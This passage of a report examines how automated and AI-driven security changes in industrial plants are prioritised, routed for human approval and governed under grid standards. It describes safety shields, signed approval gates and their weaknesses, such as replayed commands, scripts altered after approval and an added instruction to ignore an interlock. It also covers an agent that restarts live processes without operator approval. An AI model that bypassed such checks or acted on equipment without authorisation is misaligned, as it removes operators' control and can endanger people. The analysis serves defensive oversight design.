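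Taking a controller off the public internet can extend the patch deadline without any change to the firmware. Suppose a flaw is automatable, gives total control and is not in the KEV catalogue. The deadline is three days if the controller is exposed, but 60 days if a firewall rule takes it off the public internet. The longer deadline leaves room for a bench test and perhaps a maintenance window. If the same flaw is in the catalogue, the deadline is three days even with the firewall rule, though the rule may still be worth having.

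### Scoring the same flaw on three devices

BOD 26-04 is a simplified relative of Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method that replaces numerical scores with decision trees. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* describes a tree for organisations that install patches. Its inputs are the state of exploitation, the system's exposure, whether an attack can be automated, and the human impact, which combines safety with damage to the organisation's mission. Its 72 paths lead to four outcomes: defer, scheduled (wait for regular maintenance), out-of-cycle (act at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary) and immediate.

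Only three of the 72 paths lead to "immediate", and all three require active exploitation, an openly accessible system and high or very high human impact. The definition of "immediate" includes pausing the organisation's regular operations if necessary. Pausing a website is an inconvenience, but an unplanned pause at a refinery is itself a hazard, and some of the equipment would need hours to shut down safely.

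SSVC takes account of what the device does, but only as a reason to patch sooner. CERT/CC elsewhere lists a patch's negative side effects among the factors to consider, but the example tree has no branch for them. CERT/CC says an organisation that fears failed changes can lower the outcomes throughout the tree. This adjustment is blunt because lowering a branch to protect a fragile controller also delays the patch for all the servers on that branch that could take it safely.

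A numerical score designed for OT has a similar gap. Muth and Margraf (2026), in *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL*, calculate an urgency index

U = max(CVSS, 5) × C × E + 5 × EPSS + K

Here C is the device's criticality. E is its exposure, which is 1.5 if the device is visible on the internet and 1 otherwise. EPSS is the estimated probability, from 0 to 1, that someone will exploit the flaw within 30 days. K is 5 if the flaw is in the KEV catalogue and 0 otherwise. A score of 22 or more is critical, 14 or more is high and 7 or more is medium.

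The criticality C depends on how close the device is to the physical process. Sensors and controllers get 1.5, operator screens and SCADA servers get 1.25, and everything further away gets 1. These values are easy to assign automatically, but closeness is a poor measure of how serious a failure would be. For example, a SCADA server that monitors 40 substations gets a lower value than the controller in any one of them.

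This example compares the methods on three devices in a hypothetical factory: a data-logging server, a packaging-line controller and a safety controller. All three contain the same flaw, which is in the KEV catalogue. It gives attackers total control of a device, but they cannot automate its exploitation. Its CVSS score is 8.0 and its EPSS score is 0.1. All three sit behind a firewall on the factory network. For SSVC, the example assumes that the human impact is low for the server, medium for the packaging line and very high for the safety controller.

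| Device | BOD 26-04 | SSVC | Muth and Margraf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-logging server | 14 days | Scheduled | 13.5, medium |
| Packaging-line controller | 14 days | Scheduled | 17.5, high |
| Safety controller | 14 days | Out-of-cycle | 17.5, high |

The directive would not bind a private factory, but its column shows that the four questions do not distinguish between the devices. Muth and Margraf's index separates the controllers from the server, but it gives the same score to a machine that folds cardboard boxes and a machine that prevents explosions. SSVC correctly singles out the safety controller and ranks its patch ahead of the others. This ranking is a sensible guide to urgency, but it would be dangerous to let a program that can restart equipment act on it.

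Muth and Margraf tested their index on a fictional water utility, where its ranking matched SSVC's more closely than the ranking from CVSS alone did (rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.68). They describe this as an indirect check, since the index and SSVC share inputs. The comparison also can't show whether the index handles change risk well, because SSVC's decision tree leaves that risk out too.

The industrial security firm Dragos comes closest to recognising how plants work. It sorts flaws into "now", "next" and "never". According to Dragos' *Launched*, 3% of the vulnerabilities reported in 2025 needed immediate action, 71% could wait for the next maintenance cycle or be handled with compensating controls, and 27% did not warrant a fix. (A second Dragos page gives 2% for "now".) For most flaws, then, Dragos treats waiting for maintenance as normal and compensating controls as legitimate.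 But the classes describe flaws, and Dragos cannot know whether a particular factory has a spare for its packaging line.

### Hard and soft rules

Urgency scores measure how soon to act, so separate rules are needed to determine which plans may run without human approval. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) divides such rules into hard and soft. Breaking a hard rule always blocks the action or sends it to a person. Breaking a soft rule only raises a warning. The system weighs that warning with other information, sometimes by asking a language model, and then allows the action or escalates it.

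The framework's examples come from office work. A hard rule sends payments above a set limit to a person, while trades in volatile shares get a soft flag. An agent that answers customer email illustrates the framework, which has not yet been tested in production or against alternatives.

The distinction between hard and soft rules applies fairly well to a plant. "No firmware change on a safety controller without a reviewer" is a hard rule, because the software can check it against a list and no argument about context should override it. "This device has exchanged unusual traffic since its last rating" is a good soft rule. The traffic may be harmless, but together with a planned restart it is a reason to ask a reviewer.

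Two details in the framework would need tightening first. Cheng and colleagues' table of policies blocks any reading of credential files, but their sample rule for the same case allows it with human approval, which is a very different instruction in a plant. They also classify the rule on destructive commands as hard but add a check by a language model, without explaining whether the model can approve a command. If it can, the rule is soft. Routing by the model's own confidence has further problems, which depend on how often confident plans are wrong.

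### A routing table for one factory

The table below is an original example with invented times. For two possible changes to the factory's three devices, it compares how long recovery would take if the change failed with how long the factory could cope with the failure. The policy threshold allows a plan to run automatically if recovery would take no more than half the time the factory could cope and a failure could not endanger anyone.

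| Device | Change | Worst realistic result | Recovery | Factory can cope for | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-logging server | Firewall | Readings stop arriving | 5 minutes | 24 hours, while other devices store them | Automatic |
| Data-logging server | Firmware | Server does not start | 6 hours | 24 hours | Automatic |
| Packaging-line controller | Firewall | Line stops receiving orders | 5 minutes | 1 hour, on orders already loaded | Automatic |
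| Packaging-line controller | Firmware | Controller does not start | 2 days, for a replacement | 8 hours, on a second line | Reviewer |
| Safety controller | Firewall | Operators miss its alarms | 5 minutes | No time while the process runs | Reviewer |
| Safety controller | Firmware | Process does not shut down when it should | Unknown; the fault may stay hidden | No time while the process runs | Reviewer, with the process stopped |

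The packaging line shows why rating the device is not enough. The factory has not classed the line's controller as business-critical because the second line can take over for a shift. A rule based only on criticality would therefore let the controller's firmware update run without approval, even though a failed update would stop deliveries for most of two days. Considering only the type of change would instead send the server's firmware update to a reviewer unnecessarily.

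The five-minute recoveries depend on the software testing the connection right after it changes the firewall and removing the rule if the test fails. Without that test, a mistake made at ten in the evening might last until the morning shift. Recovery would then take about eight hours, and the packaging line's firewall change would need a reviewer too.

Urgency does not appear in the table because it should not change the route. With a 14-day target, the packaging line's reviewer has to answer in time for a break between production runs in that period. If the target is three days, someone telephones the same reviewer today. The safety controller's next planned shutdown may be five months away, so its reviewer would first decide whether the firewall change gives enough protection until then. CERT/CC warns that a firewall rule reduces exposure only until somebody changes it, so the factory should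 record the rule as part of the plan, with a named owner.

The exact threshold is a judgement. Allowing half the available time leaves a margin for a slow recovery, and a cautious factory could use a quarter. Choosing well would require the break-even calculation, which compares the harm from bad plans with the harm from waiting.

### How ratings go wrong

Every route in the table depends on facts about the devices, and many owners lack them. CISA describes an OT asset inventory as a critical first step in reducing risk. Fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have any network monitoring, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, so most owners can't check a paper inventory against the devices communicating on their network.

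An automated inventory can also contain devices that do not exist. Muth and Margraf had a language model extract the equipment from a written description of their water utility. In all five runs, it found the seven real entries and added one called "Windows (unknown version)". The later stages of the program accurately looked up flaws for the nonexistent entry, and thirty of them reached the final report, about 8.5% of its total. Muth and Margraf recommend that a person check the inventory before anything else runs, which is quick because the equipment rarely changes. Their model also assigned each device's criticality, but their accuracy figures cover only the names and versions.

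Dragos found that companies often misclassify engineering workstations and operator screens as office IT because they run Windows. A program that uses this classification will patch and reboot them overnight with the laptops. An engineer responding to a fault at the plant may then find that the only computer that can communicate with its controllers is in the middle of an update.

Dependencies are harder to see. Dragos describes ransomware attacks on servers that host several virtual machines, which left operators unable to monitor or control equipment that was still working. A failed routine update on such a host could have the same effect. Because the host doesn't control any equipment itself and may belong to the IT department, a group that rates devices one by one could easily rate it a 2. A better test is to ask what would stop if the device were switched off, then check the answer by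 switching it off during a planned shutdown.

Ratings can also become outdated. If the factory sells its second packaging line in March, the remaining controller becomes business-critical, but the database still lists it as non-critical. An audit of the software would not reveal the problem. The factory can address this by giving each rating an expiry date and requiring a new rating whenever somebody adds, removes or rewires equipment. If a rating has expired, the plan should go to a reviewer.

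The opposite mistake is to call everything critical. Raters are tempted to do this because they get blamed for an outage if they rate a device too low, but not for one more approval request. A scoring formula can have the same effect. Muth and Margraf pass a flaw on for further analysis if it scores above 12, but for certain devices, including likely targets of an attack, a score above 5 is enough. Their formula starts from a minimum of 5 and multiplies it by 1.5 for a controller, so every flaw on a controller scores at least 7.5. The lower threshold therefore excludes no flaws on controllers labelled as targets. They chose this deliberately to avoid missing flaws, and it is defensible when the result is a longer report. If the same threshold decided which plans need human approval, reviewers would receive every plan for these controllers.

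The corrected procedure for AISA treats any device of unknown criticality as business-critical. This is right for a plant with a few gaps in its records, but at a plant with no proper inventory it sends nearly everything to the reviewers, leaving them less time for any plan that could stop the turbines. Such a plant should limit automation to the devices it has rated, and rate the rest before automating further. To find the top class quickly, the group could ask the control room operators which ten devices they would restore first after a total blackout. They usually know, and the limit of ten prevents them from naming every device.

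## What forms does human oversight take in industrial plants?

A plant can keep a person in charge of automated security changes by having someone approve each plan. It can also limit the software to giving advice, decide in advance what the software may do, or let it act and have someone check the result later. The table describes the usual form of six such arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who acts first | If nobody answers | How to undo the action |
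|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Software recommends, and a person makes the change | Nothing changes | The same person reverses it by hand |
| Approval before each action | Software prepares the change and waits for a reviewer | Nothing changes | A prepared undo script, which may need approval too |
| Dual approval | Software prepares the change; security and operations must both accept | Nothing changes, even if one of them has accepted | Either can ask for the undo script; operations picks the time |
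| Pre-approved actions | Software acts, within limits that people set earlier | The action runs | It expires, or the control room cancels it |
| Automatic action with a veto period | Software announces the change and waits for a fixed time | The change runs | A veto before it starts; an undo script afterwards |
| Review afterwards | Software acts and keeps a log | The change stays | A reviewer orders the reversal, perhaps a day late |

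Authors often describe a human as "in the loop" if the action waits for a person, and "on the loop" if the software goes ahead while a person watches and can step in. They use both labels loosely, so the labels are a weaker guide to how an arrangement will behave on nights and weekends, when staff may be unavailable, than what the software does when nobody answers.

### Choosing between the arrangements

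The most cautious form of oversight limits AI to giving advice. In *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems*, Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues make this the default in their design for a fleet of small nuclear reactors. One AI agent looks for vulnerabilities, another drafts remedies and a third checks the drafts for safety. The agents only observe and report unless a person authorises them to do more.

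The team tested the agents on simulated reactors. With the strongest model, 96% of sessions passed every check for one reactor and 91% for three, while the time to produce a report rose from 58 to 116 seconds. (The paper gives 25 sessions per setting, which cannot produce exactly 91%.) A larger fleet would therefore give operators more reports to read and more mistakes to find. The team left studying the operators' workload for later.

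A plant that wants approval before each action has to decide how much counts as one action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how people control AI agents, found approval steps in 15 commercial products, most of which ask about every command or call. Under that approach, a firmware plan could require separate approvals to isolate the controller, update it, restart it and verify the result. The reviewer could stop after isolation if the control room lost more of its view than expected.

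But 50 controllers would then produce 200 requests. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI in network operations, warns that repeated requests with little information encourage routine approval. A reasonable compromise is one approval for the whole script and another for the restart, which is the step most likely to interrupt the process.

Dual approval divides the decision by expertise. Security staff judge whether the fix removes the flaw, and operations staff judge whether the process can tolerate the change that day. Conventional firmware updates already work roughly this way. The drawback is that both approvers must be available. If each answers on 80% of nights, and their absences are unrelated, both answer on only 64%.

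In a master's report on industrial cybersecurity, O'Hara (2026) partly automates the trade-off between security and continuity of operations. One program scores an incident for security, and another scores the same evidence for continuity. A third compares the scores and refers contested decisions to a person. In a pilot with five scenarios, the two scores differed meaningfully in every case.

Conflicting scores are a useful warning, but matching scores give little assurance that the programs are right, because both read the same evidence. In AISA's substation example, both could treat CVE-2024-21302 as a firmware flaw and differ only on when to install the fix. O'Hara also keeps high-impact actions under human authority, which gives a person some chance of noticing an error that both programs share.

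When actions are pre-approved, people make the decision before an emergency. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for office security teams, lets software gather information freely and log its actions. The software may also carry out reversible containment, such as quarantining a mailbox, after a second program checks the reasoning. Riskier commands run only after an analyst clicks a button.

Even a short loss of control at a substation can do lasting harm, so reversibility is a poor test of whether an action needs human approval. A plant should instead pre-approve particular actions on particular devices, as in the corrected procedure for AISA, and choose a time limit carefully, because a device is exposed again when its temporary firewall rule expires. The software should warn the control room before the rule expires and prompt operators to decide whether to renew it.

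With a veto period, a change goes ahead unless someone objects before a deadline. If the notification goes to someone who has left the company, nobody objects and the change runs. Requiring confirmation that someone has read the message would help, but a plant that can get this confirmation could usually ask for a decision as well. A veto period suits a change that is unlikely to harm the process but might annoy someone, such as moving a nightly log transfer to a different hour.

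Human review after the fact is suitable when an action cannot affect the industrial process, such as copying network traffic for analysis. By looking over a week of these actions, a reviewer can still learn, for example, that the software keeps investigating the same harmless maintenance laptop.

### ADS-OT: a different level of approval for each action

A single plant can use several of these arrangements at once. ADS-OT (Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology), for example, assigns a level of approval to each action. Ghanem designed it because attackers who use AI can now move faster than a plant's periodic security reviews (*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, 2026). ADS-OT adjusts the protections around the controllers, such as monitoring, login checks, decoys and network segmentation, but does not install firmware.

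Each action needs an entry in a catalogue before the system goes live. The entry lists the assets affected, the security benefit, the side effects on operations, the approval needed, the maximum duration, the rollback procedure and what to record. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is a valid entry, but "Block suspicious traffic" is not, because it doesn't specify the protocol, the machines, the duration or who must approve it.

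ADS-OT separates recommending an action from executing it. The program cannot observe directly whether, say, an attacker has stolen an engineer's password. It keeps a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for such hidden facts, and updates it with each new observation. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then proposes an action from the catalogue. A separate safety shield determines whether the proposal runs:

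```
executed action = π(b)      if Σ(π(b), b) = 1
                  a_safe    otherwise
```

Here b is the belief, π(b) is the action the policy proposes for that belief, and Σ is the shield. The shield returns 1 only if the proposed action satisfies the plant's constraints and change-control rules, has the approvals it needs, and can be rolled back. The fallback, a_safe, is a designated action such as changing nothing or only increasing passive monitoring.

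If the policy proposes restricting the commands that a workstation can send to a PLC and the operator doesn't answer, the shield returns 0 and ADS-OT records more traffic instead. This protects the process from an unapproved change, but it does not stop an attacker who already controls the workstation. At the next step, the policy makes a new proposal from an updated belief. The equation does not specify whether a late approval applies to the new proposal, so whoever builds the system has to decide.

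Training also includes a penalty for unsafe actions, but Ghanem does not rely on it because a large enough benefit could outweigh it, as with AISA's reward. The shield blocks a forbidden action whatever its expected benefit. For example, its rules prohibit active scanning of fragile PLCs and unauthorised changes to safety instrumented systems. They also prohibit changes to network segmentation during an emergency unless someone has approved them in advance.

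Ghanem requires the shield to be independent of the learned policy, but in the equation both use the same belief b. If b gives a high probability to normal production while the plant is recovering from a fault, the shield could pass an action it should block. A safer design would take the plant's operating mode directly from the control system or the operators.

In one scenario in the article, the need for approval grows with the possible harm. An engineer enters a password on a fake login page, and someone then uses the account at an odd hour. ADS-OT proposes an extra login check for new vendor sessions, session recording and closer monitoring, none of which affects the process. Hours later, engineering software starts on a workstation with no scheduled maintenance. ADS-OT proposes decoy project files and closer checks on commands to the PLCs, and alerts an analyst. If the evidence gets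 stronger, it can propose restricting those commands or isolating a non-critical network path, but an operator must approve either step.

### From advice to low-risk automation

Ghanem recommends introducing the system in five stages:

1. Record the plant's assets, accounts, normal communications, critical processes and safety constraints.
2. Choose which protections may change automatically. Logging, session recording and decoys are good early candidates. Restrictions on commands come only after extensive review.
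3. Train and test the policy in a simulated plant that includes ordinary maintenance, false alarms and delayed data as well as attacks.
4. Run the system as an adviser. It explains each recommendation and records whether the operator accepts it.
5. Automate only passive, reversible actions that are unlikely to affect production. Other actions still need approval unless someone has authorised them in advance for a specific emergency.

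The advisory stage is useful even if the plant never automates anything. If operators refuse 40 of the first 100 recommendations, and 30 of those refusals concern the same gateway, the plant has probably found a mistake in its model of that gateway before the mistake could do any damage. Operators can be wrong to refuse, though, so someone has to check what happened after the refusals.

### The ADS-OT simulation

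Ghanem tested ADS-OT on a simulated factory with 120 employees, three production cells and 74 OT assets, including 12 PLCs. The attack began with reconnaissance and phishing and ended with an attempt to change a PLC's program. Ghanem compared four strategies over 1,000 attack episodes. The static baseline used the factory's existing protections, and the risk-based version added monitoring at the gateway and engineering workstation. Rule-based adaptation reacted whenever a measurement crossed a threshold, while ADS-OT acted on its combined belief.

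| Strategy | Attacks that affected the process | Mean time to containment | False positives per day | Burden (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static baseline | 24.7% | 310 minutes | 9 | 22 |
| Static risk-based controls | 13.1% | 220 minutes | 13 | 31 |
| Rule-based adaptation | 7.1% | 145 minutes | 22 | 44 |
| ADS-OT | 3.3% | 90 minutes | 11 | 36 |

Containment time starts at the attacker's first action and is measured only for attacks that the defences contained. A false positive is a harmless event that the system sends to an analyst. The burden index combines analyst workload, storage, computing and added network delay.

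ADS-OT did better than rule-based adaptation in every column. A rule reacts to each odd login separately, while ADS-OT can wait until an odd login coincides with unusual activity on a workstation. This probably explains much of the fall in false positives from 22 to 11 a day. If each false positive takes an analyst ten minutes, analysts would spend almost two hours less on them each day, which matters in a company of 120 people.

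ADS-OT's advantage over the static strategies is less clear than Ghanem suggests. It imposes a higher burden than either of them, although a chart caption describes it as dominating both. A factory with one part-time security analyst might sensibly settle for the risk-based controls, which nearly halve the baseline's rate of successful attacks and have a burden score of 31.

The simulation does not isolate the effect of human approval, because all four strategies followed the same hard constraints, including a ban on blocking critical traffic without approval. The mean detection time fell from 196 minutes with the static baseline to 51 with ADS-OT, and the time between detection and containment fell from about 114 minutes to about 39. Approval would add to the time between detection and containment, but the results do not include a breakdown of that time or the number of proposals that operators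 refused.

Measuring the effect of approval would require running ADS-OT with and without it, using simulated reviewers who answer at different speeds and sometimes make mistakes. The results would also need to include production lost to bad security actions, which the burden index leaves out. They would still depend on the simulation's assumptions that the gateway and workstation provide reliable data and that the training attacks are representative. Ghanem says a less mature plant should use ADS-OT only for advice.

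### A signature for each machine action

An approval rule is only useful if the software cannot bypass it. Graul, Żarski and Mikołajewski, in the journal *Applied Sciences*, describe an AI agent for maintenance and production scheduling that has to obtain a cryptographic approval before any physical machine action. The design has three main parts:

- An Asset Administration Shell, a standardised digital description of a machine, supplies the agent with technical parameters. This reduces the risk that the language model invents a value.
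- OPC UA, a common standard for communication between industrial devices, carries out the action. The agent can only call predefined functions, and the PLC keeps them within its safety limits.
- The approval gate blocks the call until there is a documented human authorisation.

If nobody answers the approval request, the machine does nothing. An approved action may not be reversible, because a function that starts a machine may not come with one that restores its previous state.

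Graul and colleagues made approval mandatory partly because 47% of respondents in a survey of 117 people in industry called human oversight irreplaceable. The survey is evidence of what employees want, but it doesn't measure how well they catch errors. The team also cites companies' safety and accountability requirements, which are a stronger reason to require approval.

In laboratory tests, the maintenance case took 14.9 seconds including human approval, and the system's processing accounted for 1.7 seconds of that. The scheduling case took 62 seconds, including about 15 seconds of processing. Experts estimated that doing the same work by hand would take about 8 minutes and 25 to 40 minutes, respectively. Each measured time comes from a single scripted run with one human response, and the team presents the results only as a sign that the approach is feasible. A person who answers a prepared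 prompt in 13 seconds during a demonstration may need much longer to judge an unfamiliar firmware update.

A cryptographic gate typically uses a digital signature. The reviewer's device signs the exact command with a secret key, and software near the machine rejects any command without a valid signature. If anyone changes even one character after approval, the signature no longer matches. One of AISA's problems is that it writes its script after the expert has approved the plan. A cryptographic gate would fix this if the expert signed the script itself.

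*OT Actuation Finality* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working proposal for an internet standard), lists several ways an approved command with a valid signature can go wrong before it runs. Someone can replay an old command to close a breaker. A permit to work, the written permission for a hazardous job, can expire while the command waits in a queue. Someone can also add an instruction after approval to ignore a safety interlock. The signature therefore needs to cover options such as ignoring an interlock, as well as an expiry time, and the machine has to reject a command it has already carried out.

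An approval check can also cause harm if it is in the wrong place. In another Internet-Draft, Morrison proposes that a control point refuse any command whose human authorisation is missing or invalid, but forbids placing this check in the path that a safety function uses to shut equipment down. Waiting for a signature there could, for example, delay closing a valve in response to a pressure sensor.

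### An agent that restarts live processes

Other researchers leave the operator out of the decision. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained an agent at KTH in Stockholm that decides by itself whether to restart parts of a running plant. The plant was a software emulation of two operator-screen servers, an engineering workstation, two PLCs and two water tanks. The attacker started in the office network and tried to reach the workstation or a server, learn how it controlled the PLCs, and then tamper with a tank.

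Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six counts of network packets. It can do nothing, reset one of the three supervisory computers, reset one tank process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the target and changes its password and network address, which locks the attacker out but can briefly disrupt the process.

Le and Stadler assigned penalty points to each situation. An attacker who has broken into a computer adds 1.5 points per period, or 3.5 after learning how it controls the PLCs. A corrupted tank process adds 10. Resetting a computer adds 2 and resetting a tank process adds 3, which comes to 12 if everything is reset. The agent tries to minimise the total over 100 periods.

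These numbers determine how readily software interrupts production. Le and Stadler compared the agent with a simple rule that multiplies the probability of corruption by 10 and resets the process if the result exceeds a threshold based on the reset cost. If the threshold is 3, the rule resets a tank once the probability passes 30%, and at that point seven in ten resets would interrupt a healthy process. The learned agent also considers later periods, so its cut-off may be higher or lower.

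The KTH agent's penalty for a restart is always 3, regardless of the state of the tanks. An operator could know that it is a bad time to restart, as it was on the gas pipeline test-bed when the compressor was off, but the agent's only input is packet counts.

Le and Stadler collected 40,000 periods of traffic, or about 14 days, to train the agent. Their best version kept 500 running guesses about how far the attacker had got and updated them with each new set of counts. In simulation, this version had lower costs than the threshold rule against all three types of attacker. In the emulated plant, over 20 episodes for each attacker, its costs were close to those of an agent that could see everything the attacker did. As Le and Stadler expected, its costs were somewhat higher there than in simulation.

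This is a good result for an agent that sees so little. But the score combines attack damage and restart costs, so it does not show how often the agent restarted a healthy tank. The model also assumes that every action takes effect immediately, while a real controller takes time to restart. In *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, Pogorelec (2026) points out another weakness, which is that the agent updates its guesses using a model of the attacker's behavior. A real plant would not have such a model for its next attacker.

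Operators have no role in the agent's decisions, and there is no approval step or veto. The experiment includes operators only as background traffic that imitates an engineer at the workstation. Le and Stadler leave operational safety to future work and plan to add safety constraints when they test the approach with a partner on an industrial test-bed.

A plant could use part of the work sooner. Pogorelec suggests showing operators the estimated probability that an attacker has taken over each computer, which would not require reinforcement learning. The operator would then decide whether to restart, with the estimate as advice.

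### What plant operators actually use

There is little evidence from working plants. Ghanem, Le and Stadler, and Rodiles Delgado and colleagues all used simulated or emulated plants, and Graul and colleagues worked in a laboratory. The clearest deployment by an operator is MOSAICS, which protects control systems at US Navy facilities. According to *More Situational Awareness for Industrial Control Systems (MOSAICS)*, the project began after two US military commands identified a need in 2016 to defend critical infrastructure. It aimed to automate selected procedures for detecting, limiting and recovering from attacks.

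Johns Hopkins APL, which developed MOSAICS with three US national laboratories, reports a 100% success rate and fewer than 1% false positives in initial testing. The Navy tested the system at Naval Facilities Southwest in California, then licensed it for another year and sought funding for more bases, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting. APL engineer Harley Parkes said an incident with a contractor, outside the planned tests, showed the system's real value. MOSAICS can help operators work out whether a physical effect has a mechanical cause.

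The Navy's decision to keep paying for MOSAICS is better evidence of usefulness than the developer's test scores, but mainly for detection and advice. APL says that the system lets operators detect and characterise attacks now and will "eventually" support automated response. R&D World calls it semi-automated and says it extends what a human operator can do. The U.S. Navy mentions response protocols tied to physical devices, so some response may already be in use, but none of these accounts reports how often operators approve or refuse an action.

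Commercial accounts also describe people making the decisions. HighByte, a vendor of industrial data software, has worked with customers at the drug company Bayer and the eye-care company Alcon on how much AI should do in factories. In IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, HighByte says that for now AI assists and humans decide. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* similarly describes today's agents as coordinating work, for instance by choosing a technician or flagging a recommendation for review. Both accounts concern factory work in general, and HighByte has a product to sell. They make it plausible that AI usually just advises, but they are not evidence about security fixes on controllers.

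Data on how people perform alongside these systems is also scarce in network operations. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* found no study that mainly followed people over time as they worked with an AI agent in live use. A plant that ran ADS-OT's advisory stage could help fill this gap by publishing its record of accepted and refused recommendations and what happened after each one.

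## When do laws and standards require a person to authorise the change?

Binding rules for North America's high-voltage grid require utilities to authorise changes to their more important controllers. Most other documents that recommend human approval are voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes them compulsory.

A duty to authorise a change is different from a duty to oversee an AI system. The grid rules require authorisation for new firmware whether an engineer or a program planned the update. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems, and a company could meet that duty by having someone watch the software and stop it when necessary, without approving each change.

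### The grid rules in force

NERC's reliability standards become binding in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. CIP-007 covers security patches and CIP-010 covers configuration changes. The versions in force in December 2026 are CIP-007-6 and CIP-010-4. NERC's *Errata and Supplemental Petition for Approval* lists both for retirement.

FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved their successors, CIP-007-7.1 and CIP-010-5, in March and took effect on 26 May. Both standards become mandatory on 1 July 2028, according to the *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards. IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026) gives the same date for Ontario. Utilities may switch early, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect, so the first opportunity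 came in late November 2026. Neighbouring utilities could therefore be working under different versions. NERC is holding sessions on the new standards, including early adoption, from 7 to 11 December, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026).

Both standards exempt owners that have only low-impact systems, so they probably do not cover the substation that feeds a town. The utility can then choose whether to require a person's approval for changes there, unless another rule applies. Both standards cover the controllers at the medium-impact substation with three 345-kilovolt lines.

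### Who has to sign for a delay?

NERC's *CIP-007-6* requires utilities to check at least every 35 calendar days whether newly released security patches apply to their systems. Within 35 days of completing that check, they must either install each applicable patch, create a dated mitigation plan, or revise an existing plan. A mitigation plan lists the actions that will deal with the flaw and how long they will take.

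Suppose the utility finishes a check on 1 March and the manufacturer releases new firmware on 2 March. The next check can wait until 5 April, and the utility then has until 10 May to act, which is 69 days after the release. It can choose a mitigation plan instead of installing the firmware. The standard sets no maximum length for that plan, so the firmware could wait for an outage in October while a firewall rule protects the controller. This timetable is much looser than the three-day deadline in BOD 26-04, but it suits equipment that a utility can rarely switch off.

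The rule does not cover devices that nobody can update or that have no source of patches. This excludes many old controllers whose manufacturers no longer support them.

The utility must carry out a mitigation plan on time unless the CIP Senior Manager (the executive responsible for compliance with these standards) or a delegate approves a revision or extension. A new plan does not need this approval, but Folkerth (2018), in *Patch Management Mitigation Plans*, advises managers to review new plans. NERC's *CIP-007-7* keeps the 35-day periods and the same approver.

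The patch rule therefore requires a particular person's approval to postpone a fix, but not to write the first plan. A program such as AISA could write that plan without anyone reading it, but this would be unwise because the plan commits the utility to a date. If the program sets a 30-day deadline and the substation's next outage is five months away, the utility has to arrange an early outage or ask the senior manager for an extension. Someone from the control room could spot this problem before the plan is final.

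### Authorising and testing the change

CIP-010 applies when the utility installs the firmware. The version in force requires the utility to keep a baseline, which is a record of each system's firmware or operating system, other software, open network ports and patches. The utility must authorise and document changes that depart from this baseline.

NERC's *CIP-010-5* drops the compulsory baseline. It requires the utility to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of its technical security controls, such as network access restrictions. Its examples of such changes include firmware updates, but the utility defines which changes count. The utility must also verify the source and integrity of new software before installing it, if the supplier provides a way to do so. That check would catch counterfeit firmware but not genuine firmware that fixes the wrong flaw.

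Testing before installation is required only for high-impact systems. For a medium-impact substation, the utility must verify after installation that the change has not harmed the security controls it altered. Under CIP-010-5, the utility can use automatically generated evidence for this.

Neither of these tests covers the physical process. A firmware update could leave every password and port correctly set but stop the controller from closing a breaker, and the utility would still pass the test that CIP-010 requires. The bench test and the functional test in the conventional procedure check for that kind of fault, so a reviewer should ask for their results even when the compliance file is complete.

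Some devices can't perform every security function the standards require. Under the new versions, a utility may decide for itself that a device cannot, for example, log certain events, and choose an equally effective protection instead. FERC was concerned that regulators would lose track of these exceptions, so it ordered NERC to set criteria for them and make utilities report them, though utilities don't need prior approval. The exception does not apply to the authorisation of changes, which a utility must still obtain whatever the device's technical limits.

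### Can a standing approval count?

A standing approval authorises a program in advance to make certain changes, so nobody has to approve each one. CIP-010-4's examples of evidence include an electronic authorisation for each change, given by an individual or group with the authority to give it. CIP-010-5 adds the example of change records "authorizing systems to automate changes", which is good evidence that a standing approval can count as authorisation under the new version.

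An example of evidence is not a requirement, so it does not settle whether a person must authorise the change. The example was also meant for a different kind of system. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024), which is not itself enforceable, describes virtual machines that start up in an isolated part of the network. Software checks each machine there, installs missing patches and only then connects it to the working network. If a patch fails, the machine has not yet started its job. A substation controller is already running the substation when its update begins, so the case for automatic changes is much weaker.

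The wording of the approval also matters. The table gives three invented examples for 12 controllers of the same model. The assessments are interpretations of the two texts, not NERC rulings.

| Standing approval | Under CIP-010-4 | Under CIP-010-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Install firmware X.1.3 on the 12 listed controllers by 30 June, if the bench test passes | Probably sufficient | Probably sufficient |
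| Install any security update from the manufacturer on the 12 listed controllers | Doubtful, because nobody knows yet what will change | Arguable, if the record sets tests and an expiry date |
| Make any change the program considers necessary | Very weak | Weak, because nobody has set any limits |

The first is a batch approval. CIP-010-5 allows a utility to manage changes "individually or by group", which supports a single review for identical controllers. The second is riskier because it would let the program install next year's firmware at a substation even if someone had replaced the radio link since the approval. AISA's stored scripts would need at least this kind of approval before they run again.

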